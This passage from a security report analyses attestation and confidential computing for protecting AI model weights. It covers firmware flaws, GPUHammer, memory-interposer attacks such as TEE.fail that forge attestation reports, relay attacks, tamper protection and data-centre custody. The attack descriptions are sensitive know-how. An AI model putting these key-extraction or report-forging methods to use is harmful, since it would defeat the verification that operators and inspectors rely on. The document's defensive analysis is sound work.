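Adding a signature check would not stop an attacker who could change the firmware after the check but before it was used. Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, prevents this by performing every step in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor checks the signature and version, copies the firmware into the controller's memory and locks that memory before the controller starts, so the operating system cannot replace the approved copy.

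FAARM blocked every attack in Hasan's tests and took about 1.6 milliseconds. But Hasan only emulated the system in software, so these results are weak evidence of its speed or security on a real GPU. Without hardware write protection, FAARM also can't fully prevent tampering during a restart.

The published version check is also wrong, because it accepts only firmware with a higher version number than the last accepted one. After installing version 5, a device would reject that same version the next time it started. A working design must also accept an equal version number.

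### Flaws in approved firmware

Genuine firmware can also contain mistakes that let an attacker in. AMD disclosed several in its server processors in 2025 and 2026:

- **Debug access.** A February bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a flaw that could let a privileged attacker switch on a debug interface inside the chip. AMD rates it 8.7 out of 10.
- **Internal connections.** A May bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a missing lock that could give an administrator access to the processor's internal management network, and possibly a way to run code on the secure processor.
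- **Device routing.** In AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, another missing check lets an administrator change how some Zen 5 processors route requests to devices. The attacker may be able to tamper with a protected virtual machine.
- **The TPM.** AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers a bug in shared reference code that also affects TPMs implemented in AMD firmware. An ordinary program could use it to read data stored in the TPM or disrupt it.

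Attestation would not have revealed any of these flaws before their discovery. Once a fix exists, a verifier can require it, but only if it checks the field that indicates the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a flaw that AMD repaired in late 2025. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number with the repair and instead lists a separate bit in the platform information. A verifier that compared only bootloader versions could not distinguish a repaired Milan server from an unrepaired one.

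### Correct firmware on faulty hardware

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack that used Rowhammer, a bit-flipping technique, on GPUs. They tested it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. The attacker needed only permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. Flipping one bit in a model's weights could reduce its accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

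NVIDIA recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can detect and repair small errors. ECC somewhat reduces speed and memory capacity. A bit flip in the tables that control access to GPU memory could be worse than one in a model's weights, because it might let a program reach another tenant's data.

A measurement taken at boot cannot detect this corruption of the weights, because the attack leaves the firmware unchanged and the weights are loaded into memory only after the measurement.

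An operator could detect some of these errors by periodically hashing the weights in GPU memory. This works for a finished model, whose weights should stay the same. During training the weights change at every step, so the operator has no reference hash to compare against.

Hardware can also produce wrong results without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests. Such a chip may make arithmetic errors without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. It still passes attestation because its certificate and firmware are genuine. Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to catch such errors. In a simple form of screening, operators give each GPU a calculation with a known answer and remove any that get it wrong.

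### What recovery requires

An operator can't rely on compromised firmware to repair itself. An attacker who controls a BMC could make it report a successful update while keeping the malicious code. Writing an official image directly to the flash chip from outside is safer. Shen and Qin report that AMD recommends this to remove code that an attacker may have installed through the Milan start-up flaw. The advice matters even to owners who don't use SEV-SNP, because someone could plant such code before delivery.

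The rest of the recovery depends on what was wrong.

| What was wrong | What has to change | What a verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's update check | The BMC firmware, and preferably the signing keys | Refuse old BMC firmware, if the BMC can attest |
| AMD's microcode check | The BIOS, including microcode and secure processor firmware | Require the repaired version numbers |
| NVIDIA's stolen certificates | The certificates, with an explicit block on the old ones | Refuse drivers that are not on a list of exact hashes |
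| Milan's root seed | The processor | Refuse all Milan processors |

Revocation works well when the manufacturer knows which keys have leaked. BadFuse makes revocation difficult because a remote verifier can't tell which Milan processors have had their seeds stolen. AMD could revoke the certificate of a processor it knew was compromised, but an attacker has no reason to announce a theft. A customer who distrusts the host's administrators therefore has to refuse every Milan processor. An operator that trusts its own administrators can keep using Milan processors, but should permanently distrust any whose host an intruder has controlled.

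New keys don't help on Milan either, because the processor derives them from the root seed, and anyone who has the seed can do the same. Later chips could write-protect the fuses. They could also make the key depend on a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, and not just on its version number. Shen and Qin note that with the second change, AMD could no longer issue several firmware releases under one security version, and newer firmware could no longer produce the keys of older versions.

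The operator also has to replace every password, certificate and decryption key that the compromised server held. A new decryption key protects future copies of a model but not weights that an intruder has already copied.

For a training run, the operator also needs to decide which checkpoint to trust. Normally it can return to one saved before the last successful check. If the check was wrong, passing it is little evidence of safety, and the operator has to return to a checkpoint saved before the intruder could first have used the flaw. EntrySign affected processors as old as Zen 1, so on some servers the flaw would have been usable before the operator bought them. The operator then needs other evidence, such as network logs or a repeat of part of the training on unaffected machines, to decide whether to keep the model.

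## What does attestation still prove when the attacker can touch the hardware?

A verifier checks a signature rather than examining the device directly. It concludes that a particular chip made the signature because only that chip should have the key. An attacker with physical access to the chip can try to get that key.

A TEE keeps other software away from a processor's secrets, but it does much less against someone who can read the signals between the processor and its memory, or disturb the power supply so that the processor makes a mistake. If this attacker extracts the signing key, a forged report passes every check:

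1. The certificate chain leads to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer really did certify this key.
2. The revocation list does not include the certificate, because nobody has noticed the theft.
3. The signature is valid and covers the verifier's nonce, because the attacker signs a new report for each request.
4. The measurements match the reference values, because the attacker copied them from a genuine report.

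The attacker can do this on any computer, even one with no TEE. However, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the ID of the chip it came from. So the attacker can lie about the firmware and software but can't pose as a different chip.

### Glitching AMD's secure processor

AMD's secure processor, which signs attestation reports for AMD's server chips, was an early target of physical attacks. Shen and Qin cite research in which glitches (brief, precisely timed disturbances of a chip's voltage or clock) made the secure processor skip the signature check on its firmware and load malicious firmware.

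On the first SEV processors, such firmware could extract the permanent signing key. AMD introduced SEV-SNP's versioned keys to prevent this, but BadFuse, described earlier, defeated them on Milan without physical access.

### Attacks on encrypted memory

More recent attacks target main memory. Processors with a TEE encrypt the data they write there, but current server processors do this deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes a 5 and the encrypted value is a9. If a9 appears at that address again, an observer without the encryption key can tell that the program wrote the same value again. If the program's values depend on a secret, the repetitions can reveal it.

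Intel's original SGX, a TEE for desktop and laptop processors, varied the encryption with every write. It protected no more than 256 megabytes, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, Ars Technica, 2025). Server TEEs often have to encrypt terabytes, and SGX's stronger method would slow them down severely.

The table compares three attacks on server memory. The BadRAM cost comes from De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM*, the WireTap cost from SecurityWeek, and the Battering RAM cost from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop that attack.

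| Attack | Target | Access | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | Broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An interposer on the memory connection | Under $1,000 | Extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | An interposer on the memory connection | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX-protected memory; decrypted data from SEV-SNP |

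BadRAM and Battering RAM create aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a check for aliases, which Intel's server TEEs also have. Battering RAM gets past these checks because it creates aliases while the server is running. SecurityWeek reports that the attack's developers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

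Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against aliasing. This mode is unlikely to stop WireTap, which only reads memory traffic.

BadRAM does not always require physical access. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an administrator could carry out the attack in software if the manufacturer left the memory module's configuration chip unlocked. A compromised BIOS could also make it possible. Physical security therefore doesn't remove the need to check how the memory modules are configured.

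### TEE.fail

The attack in *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, works on DDR5, the newer type of server memory, which WireTap and Battering RAM did not reach. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, and they cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system kernel. Goodin reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The attacker can remove the equipment afterwards and keep using the stolen key, so a later inspection of the server might find nothing.

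| Target | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX, fifth-generation Xeon | The machine's provisioning certification key | Forging any SGX or TDX report in that machine's name |
| AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 5 EPYC | Signing keys from OpenSSL, a cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine | Signing as the software that owned the keys |
| Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX | One node's private key, and with it the network's master key | Decrypting confidential transactions |
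| NVIDIA confidential computing | A valid report from a GPU in another computer | Passing GPU attestation without protecting the workload |

The Intel result is the most serious for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a machine's provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign the machine's reports. With it, they could certify signing keys they had created themselves and forge reports. The machine had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to fully trusted machines, so even a verifier that insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted the forged reports.

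On Zen 5, AMD added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the data on its way to the memory module. The keys that Chuang and colleagues took from the AMD machine belonged to software in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system, so they would not let anyone forge an SEV-SNP report. This may not reassure a company that protects model weights, because the key to the weights could be in the same memory.

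### What this means for NVIDIA GPUs

The verifier relies on approved software in the host processor's TEE to submit only the report of the GPU that software is using. An attacker with Intel's provisioning certification key can forge the report that is meant to show that the approved software is running. The attacker's own software can then get a report from a genuine GPU in another computer and submit it.

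Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a tool for running applications inside TDX. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. The researchers did not need to own the GPU. Goodin explains that the GPU's report is not bound to a particular virtual machine.

If a key service relied on these two reports, it would send the key for the model weights to the attacker's software before the GPU became involved, so the GPU's protections would make no difference. An attested NVIDIA server is therefore no more secure than its host processor's attestation key. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that sends the key directly to the accelerator would avoid this problem, since the attacker would also need a secret from inside the accelerator.

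TEE.fail did not extract a key from a GPU. An H100 derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses, and its memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester and Wilke list integrated memory as one of two fundamental defences, though it is inflexible and limits memory size. The other defence is stronger encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned.

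But anyone who got into the package would find the H100's memory unencrypted. Wang and colleagues found that many of the accelerator TEE designs they surveyed lack memory encryption and cannot defend against physical threats. The low cost of TEE.fail is therefore a poor guide to the cost of attacking a GPU directly, which could be much higher. A direct attack would also reveal the weights themselves.

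### Reports from the wrong machine

An attacker can also mislead a verifier with a true report. Sakurai describes a relay attack in which the attacker starts a genuine TEE on a machine at home and presents its report as if it came from a cloud company's data centre. The chip is genuine and the firmware is approved, but the customer then sends confidential data to a machine that the attacker can open.

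The defence described earlier ties the report to the connection's public key. This shows that the connection ends inside the TEE, but not which building the TEE is in. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that standard attestation gives users no way to verify a TEE's location.

The defence also fails if the attacker can read the TEE's memory, which holds the private key for the connection. Anyone with that key can impersonate the TEE to the customer. Sakurai argues that with a well-designed protocol, a relay needs either this key or the attestation key. Sakurai assumes that the TEE has no undiscovered flaws, so that only a physical attack can expose either key.

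### How the acceptance rule limits the damage

The damage from one extracted key depends on which chips the verifier accepts.

| The verifier accepts | The attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Any genuine chip | A key from any such chip, including one the attacker bought |
| Any chip endorsed by a particular cloud company | A key from one of that company's servers |
| Only the chips on the operator's list | A key from one of those chips |

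Under the first rule, an attacker can buy a server and take as long as they need to extract its key. Open blockchain networks used this rule so that anyone could join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received its secret seed. The post quotes their advice not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes. Secret Network then restricted its network to a list of known nodes and stopped accepting new ones.

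Suppose a training cluster has 2,048 servers with two processors each, and the verifier accepts only the IDs of those 4,096 processors. The verifier rejects a key from a second-hand server because the ID in its certificate is not on the list. The attacker has to reach one of the listed chips, and the operator controls access to all of them. If the operator discovers that a key was stolen, it can remove that chip's ID and keep the other 4,095.

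Sakurai recommends listing chip IDs because the attestation keys change with every security update. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the machine's chip ID, and the verifier compares this ID with the one in the attestation evidence. The organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator. Sakurai works for Acompany, which developed the system.

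The prototype does not cover GPUs. An operator can add GPU identifiers to the allowlist, but should also record which GPUs belong to which processor. Otherwise, an attacker with a key from one listed processor could use a report from a listed GPU in another rack.

Processor makers offer similar endorsements for their own chips. AMD can give a cloud company a signing key that identifies the company in SEV-SNP reports. Shen and Qin note that AMD relies on the chip's own attestation key to deliver the signing key securely, so the signing key inherits any weakness in the attestation key. Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, from 2026, let the owner of an Intel machine sign a statement about the machine's ID. Sakurai expects any organisation to be able to use Intel's system, while AMD's is meant for cloud companies.

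An allowlist can't show whether someone extracted a key before the chip arrived. A courier could take the key from a new server and use it months later, after the operator has listed the chip. Sakurai suggests that operators reset the relevant keys at installation, for example with Intel's SGX Factory Reset. The operator must also take chips off the list when it sells or scraps them, because whoever gets them could otherwise extract a key that the verifier still accepts.

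A list also gives little protection to a secret that every listed machine holds. TEE.fail obtained Secret Network's master key from a single node because all the validating nodes share it. A training cluster has the same weakness if each server receives the key to the full model weights, since an attacker who compromises one server out of 2,048 can decrypt them all. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

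### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both say physical attacks are outside their TEEs' threat models. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against a physical attacker. It doesn't plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about aliasing by an attacker with access to the motherboard.

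The makers gave further reasons in statements to Goodin. Intel said fully protecting memory against physical attacks would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. AMD said SEV-SNP can help against attacks on memory that is no longer in use, but not against an interposer on a running machine. It also pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre. NVIDIA said physical controls, together with controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Its appeal to TDX is weak, because the attack worked by forging TDX reports.

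Existing processors seem unlikely to be fixed. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. Programmers can make repetitions harder to recognise by storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, but this doubles the memory the data takes up and protects only programs rewritten this way.

The makers reasonably excluded physical attacks as an engineering decision, but customers may not know this. Intel stated the limits of its memory encryption in a 2021 technical paper. But Goodin found NVIDIA claiming that its TEE protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic described protections against physical attacks in a post about TEEs for chat sessions, and Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing or false assurances.

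Part of NVIDIA's claim has a basis. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Blackwell can encrypt the PCIe link to guard against physical attacks on it. The encryption protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but not data moving between the processor and its own memory, where TEE.fail reads it.

### Who can rely on a secured building?

The makers' reply works best for an operator that owns its building, because it chooses the guards, vets the technicians and decides who may open a server. The operator can also accept only its own chips, which makes keys from other chips useless. Attestation still protects it against remote intruders who alter firmware.

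The remaining danger is an insider or a visitor with a few minutes at a rack. Because TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, the operator can make the attack harder by not giving the same person both physical access and administrator rights. This separation fails if a technician can restart the server from their own disk.

A cloud customer is in a weaker position. Many customers chose a TEE so that they would not have to trust the cloud company, but the makers' reply means they must still trust its guards and staff. Major cloud companies guard their buildings well, and most have little reason to attack their own customers, but a government could order one to carry out an attack, as Goodin notes.

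An endorsement of the company's chips helps this customer against outsiders who pose as the cloud, but not against the company itself, which signs the endorsement and has the chips. Attestation still helps against a dishonest administrator who can't enter the server room.

The reply doesn't help an outside inspector who is checking whether the owner complies with a rule, because the owner controls the secured building and every machine in it. A list of approved chips doesn't help either, because the owner has every chip on the list and can extract a key from each.

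With those keys, the owner could run forbidden software while sending the inspector reports that pass every check, or forge reports for chips that have been moved elsewhere. The inspector can't tell these reports from genuine ones by checking the cryptography. A valid report then gives little more assurance than the owner's word, unless someone else guards the chips or tamper protection erases the keys before the owner can reach them.

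## How much do tamper protection and guarded custody add?

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that secure boot only requires a chip to stop anyone from overwriting the manufacturer's public key. Attestation also needs a private key that stays secret, which an operator can protect with hardware that responds to tampering or by controlling who gets near the chip.

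### Tamper resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes physical interference hard, for example with a steel case or hard resin around the circuits. Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal, makes interference visible to someone who inspects the device afterwards. Tamper response erases secrets when a sensor detects interference. An operator who finds a broken seal knows to stop accepting the device's key, though a thief may still have a copy of it.

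A hardware security module (HSM), a device built to store and use cryptographic keys, can combine all three. In a typical high-security design, resin and a fine wire mesh surround the circuits. If a drill breaks a wire, a battery-powered sensor detects the break and the module erases the memory that holds its keys.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. The top two have the strictest physical requirements.

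| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A strong case or hard coating, with vents that block probes | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction |
| Response | Erases keys when someone opens a cover or door | Erases keys on any penetration, even without external power |
| Abnormal voltage or temperature | Sensors, or tests showing that the module stays safe | Sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys |
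| Deliberately induced faults | No specific protection | Protection required |

Cutting through the side of a Level 3 module may not trigger the erasure, although the case should be hard to cut without wrecking the circuits. Level 4 protection triggers the erasure in this case too, and also protects a module during delivery.

Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. They want tamper protection for accelerators too, but let each organisation choose the mechanisms based on its own risk assessment, so a buyer has no certified level to ask for.

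### Why accelerators are harder to seal

A hardware security module (HSM) can protect the key that decrypts a model's weights, but it is far too slow to train the model. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the accelerators, which are much harder than an HSM to enclose in tamper-resistant housing.

Heat is the most obvious obstacle to sealing an AI accelerator in a tamper-detecting envelope like those used for hardware security modules (HSMs). An H100 in a training server can draw 700 watts, while an HSM card draws tens of watts at most. Resin and mesh around the H100 would trap heat. Liquid cooling removes it, but each pipe needs an opening in the envelope, and technicians have to reach the couplings to fix leaks. The high-speed links to other GPUs and the network need openings too. Encrypting these links makes an interposer outside the envelope less useful to an attacker, but the envelope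 still has to detect a probe pushed in beside the cable.

Repairs would also set off the tamper response. If 5% of a cluster's 16,384 GPUs needed hands-on work each year, technicians would open about 820 enclosures, or more than two a day. After each repair, someone would have to inspect the server, seal it and give it new keys.

False alarms add to the problem. If each of the cluster's 2,048 servers had its own enclosure, and a vibration or temperature change falsely triggered each enclosure once in ten years, the cluster would lose a server's keys about every two days. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer interruptions but might miss a careful attacker.

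It is also unclear what the tamper response should erase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of unencrypted memory, which takes longer to overwrite than a short key. If the GPU encrypted its memory, the circuit would only have to destroy the encryption key. The attestation secret is harder to erase because it sits in fuses. The circuit could destroy it by burning the remaining fuses, but a false alarm would then leave a working GPU without an identity.

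### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips to produce a secret key, so the key doesn't have to be stored in fuses. In a common design, memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the chip powers up. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip, so each chip can derive its own key from the pattern at each start.

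A few cells vary, so the chip needs error correction. Suppose each cell gives the wrong value 5% of the time. The chance of getting a 256-bit key right from 256 cells is:

0.95²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.000002, or two in a million

If the chip uses 15 cells for each bit and takes a majority vote, the key comes out wrong only about once in 21,000 starts. To take the vote, the chip stores helper data that record whether each cell should match its key bit. The designers have to make sure the helper data don't reveal the key.

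A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in a chip, so an attacker with a microscope finds no stored key when the chip is off. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, probing also tends to destroy those variations. The post describes one project to build a signing chip around a PUF as a four-year research programme.

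Even with a PUF, the key exists in ordinary circuits while the chip is running, so a voltage glitch or a firmware flaw can expose it. TEE.fail read keys from main memory during use, which a PUF alone would not have stopped. The factory also still has to certify the right public key, as it does for a key in fuses.

### One server from factory to disposal

Custody records are supposed to show who could have touched a server before and between attestation checks. NIST's guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), demonstrates one such record, the platform certificate, on ordinary computers and servers.

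1. The manufacturer lists the server's components, with their models and serial numbers, and signs the list. The certificate also identifies the server's trusted platform module (TPM).
2. On delivery, the buyer checks the signature, confirms that the TPM has the matching private key and compares the list with the components in the server.
3. The buyer repeats the comparison while the server is in use. After an authorised repair, a further certificate, called a delta certificate, records the change.

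Step 2 would reveal a swapped drive with a different serial number, but not a copied serial number or a hidden implant, so the buyer also needs physical inspection.

| Stage | Who could alter the server | What could show it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designers, factory staff, parts suppliers | Supplier audits; X-rays and electrical tests of samples | A backdoor present in every sample |
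| Transit | Couriers, warehouse and customs staff | Numbered seals; delivery records | A copied seal |
| Acceptance test | The testers | Platform certificate; attestation; a second tester | An implant in a server that nobody opened |
| Installation | Technicians and building contractors | Photographs; a record of which GPU is in which slot | Two colluding technicians |
| Repair | Technicians, visiting engineers, suppliers of spares | Work order; delta certificate; fresh attestation | An interposer fitted and removed during a real repair |
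| Return to the manufacturer | Couriers, repair-centre staff | Shipping record; a full acceptance test when it comes back | A key extracted while the part was away |
| Destruction | Recyclers, scrap dealers | Witnessed shredding, checked against the inventory | A dead part shredded in place of the real one |

A chip's makers are the hardest to check. Thiergart and colleagues want chip companies to use anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacture and integration, because a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They also want the buyer's security requirements written into subcontractors' contracts, and they ask for an inventory of suppliers because a buyer can enforce those terms only against companies it knows about.

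For servers in transit, Ruiloba Portilla mentions a design that won't boot until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This stops a courier from starting the server, but not from opening it and working on the chips directly.

Repairs need the most attention because an open server arouses no suspicion during one. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspections before first use and periodically afterwards, but even a weekly inspection could miss an interposer that someone fits and removes in one visit. A witness who stays for the whole repair is more likely to notice it.

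The operator should take a GPU off the allowlist when sending it out for repair, as well as when selling or scrapping it, and relist it only after it passes a new acceptance test.

### The SL5 Standard's guarded rooms

Thiergart and colleagues put all systems that can reach protected models in "Red Zones", rooms modelled on those that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Staff enter through a mantrap, a space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following an authorised person in.

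At least two authorised people must be in the room at all times. Visitors and less thoroughly vetted staff need a constant escort, who logs what they do. The company rescreens the most trusted staff every 13 months. Racks for the most sensitive systems have shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels).

Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if the protected material is outside a locked container, which seems to be the case for material in a running server. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes (Goodin) to about 15 (the post on physical integrity). A burglar also has to get through the door and open the server, so five minutes is probably too short for a break-in. But an authorised technician sets off no alarm, so in that case the operator depends on the second person in the room.

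That person is only as reliable as the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can screen staff well enough to resist a state. They leave open whether governments need to help.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes a custody process for servers that run AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices:

1. Apple takes high-resolution images of the server's components during manufacture.
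2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch before shipping.
3. At the data centre, Apple checks the server again. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple certifies keys rooted in the server's Secure Enclave, a built-in security processor.
5. The user's device refuses to send data to a server whose certificate it can't validate.

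The images can reveal an added chip that has no serial number and appears on no component list, at least if it is visible. The tamper switch covers the server's journey after it is photographed. Step 5 makes the process enforceable, since a server that fails inspection gets no certificate and therefore no user data.

The outside observer makes it harder for one employee to approve a bad server. But users can't repeat the inspection, and *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) notes that Apple's approach doesn't allow independent verification by third parties. Users therefore have to trust Apple to have designed the chip well, inspected the server honestly and issued the certificate only after that inspection.

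Apple was still running a formal provisioning process in 2026. Its SOC 3 report, a type of audit report meant for the public, covers its controls over the Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). The report gives management's claims about the controls but no detailed record of each server.

However, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the service now runs on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA. This is the first time Apple has extended the service to other companies' data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model is the same.

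The custody problem is different because Apple no longer controls the building. Its 2024 account of imaging and sealing covers Apple's own servers, so it is not evidence of how Google handles its machines. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a vendor blog post, claims Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every hardware component and requires roots of trust from two independent vendors. If Apple's documentation confirms this, a stolen key from one vendor would not be enough to impersonate a server. The ledger's accuracy would still depend on whoever inspected the components and made the entries.

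### Tying a device to a known building

TEE.fail gave customers more reason to ask whether an attested machine was in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's premises. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term "proof of cloud" for any cryptographic proof that the machine is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. Four schemes attempt to provide such proof, and each relies on someone to vouch for the machine.

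**Google's host registry.** An Intel TDX report comes with a certificate containing the processor platform's ID, which the verifier looks up in a public registry. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the registry entry gives the machine's location and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and instance number in the report, so nobody can substitute a report from another customer's machine.

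Before this check existed, someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same as one from Google Cloud. The registry lets Google customers tell the two apart, but it doesn't identify the building a machine is in. The only location in the example entry in Google's documentation is "us-central1", a region with several zones.

**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** are the signed ownership statements mentioned earlier. Each processor has a permanent ID, and each machine has an instance ID that a factory reset replaces. The provider records the permanent IDs of the processors it buys. Intel signs a statement linking the processors' permanent IDs to the machine's instance ID, and the provider signs an endorsement of that instance ID. The verifier compares the endorsed ID with the one in the attestation report.

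A provider that sells a machine can reset it so that the old endorsement no longer matches. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services inside TEEs, would prefer Intel's scheme to Google's because any provider could adopt it. But when Flashbots published *Mind the Gap*, it knew of no concrete date for the deployment of Intel's scheme. It has added Google's check to its own verification software because that check is available now.

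*Proof of Cloud*, which Flashbots researchers helped write, proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the processor's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider vouches for. The processor's report contains a hash of the TPM's public key, and the verifier checks that both reports record the same boot measurements. On rented bare-metal servers, the TPM can sign only if the host started approved software. The verifier also sets a time limit for replies to detect an attacker who relays messages to a distant TPM.

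Unlike Intel's endorsements, DCEA checks the hypervisor on those servers. But providers have to give customers access to the TPM, and some may not want to reveal that much about their systems. The researchers have built a prototype on Google Cloud.

**The Proof of Cloud Alliance**, a group of blockchain and confidential-computing companies, sends people to look at the machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the first ceremony, in which participants sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb and checked the reports together. Several members would have to sign each entry in a planned public registry.

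The post on physical integrity found that only this human-witness tier was operating and that nobody could yet query the registry. Its author works at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. The method also requires checking every processor, so a cluster of 2,048 two-processor servers would need 4,096 checks. iExec, another member, has a page also called *Proof of Cloud* that describes a planned browser extension with a blue tick. A tick is easy to read, but a user with sensitive data also needs to know who inspected the machine and when.

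| Scheme | Who vouches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | A machine leaves the data centre and its entry stays |
| Intel's endorsements | The provider, with Intel identifying the processors | A thief restarts a stolen machine without resetting it |
| DCEA | The provider, the processor maker and the TPM maker | The provider certifies a TPM outside its data centre |
| Alliance | The members who inspected the machine | Someone moves the machine after the visit |

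All four depend on someone noticing when a machine moves. Under Intel's scheme, a stolen machine can keep passing attestation until its endorsement expires or the provider revokes it. If the endorsement is valid for a year, that could take most of a year. A provider could issue one-day endorsements and renew them only for machines it can still reach on its internal network, though a relay might defeat that check too.

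As with any endorsement, tamper protection and guarded custody don't protect a customer from a dishonest provider, which could attack the machines itself or give endorsed machines to someone else.

### Verifiable data centres

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from the chips to the whole data centre. Third parties would have access to tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable access controls. A company could then prove to a customer or regulator that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment, ideally without revealing model weights or all its code.

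An inspector could check the records of a repair against one another. Suppose a GPU's identity disappears from the attestation results at 14:10 and a new one appears at 14:40. The work order should name both GPUs, the door log should show two authorised technicians, and the video should show them opening only that server. A technician who fitted an interposer would have to hide it from the camera. If a replacement had no matching work order, the inspector could ask about that specific replacement.

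Ruiloba Portilla, whose report Aarne supervised, notes that inspectors would have to check cameras on site and that sophisticated attackers could bypass them. Even if a camera signs its video with a protected key, someone can place a screen showing fake footage in front of it.

Security cameras may also conflict with the SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues). The standard bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones, but it does so in a rule about devices for communication and collaboration and doesn't specify whether the ban covers security cameras. A camera that outsiders can access might also record passwords or the layout of a secret system. Placing cameras at doors and rack fronts, and keeping the video on site for inspectors, would reduce that risk.

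Aarne says much of the technology exists in some form but needs more research and precise standards before governments can require it or base agreements on it.

Tamper protection and guarded custody largely move trust from the chip to guards, inspectors and cameras. But processor makers already exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which leaves the building's guards to prevent them. Naming the provider at least tells customers whose guards they are relying on. Guarded custody also makes an attack harder to hide. The post on physical integrity calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment past guards, install it and retrieve the data, and several people may know about it.

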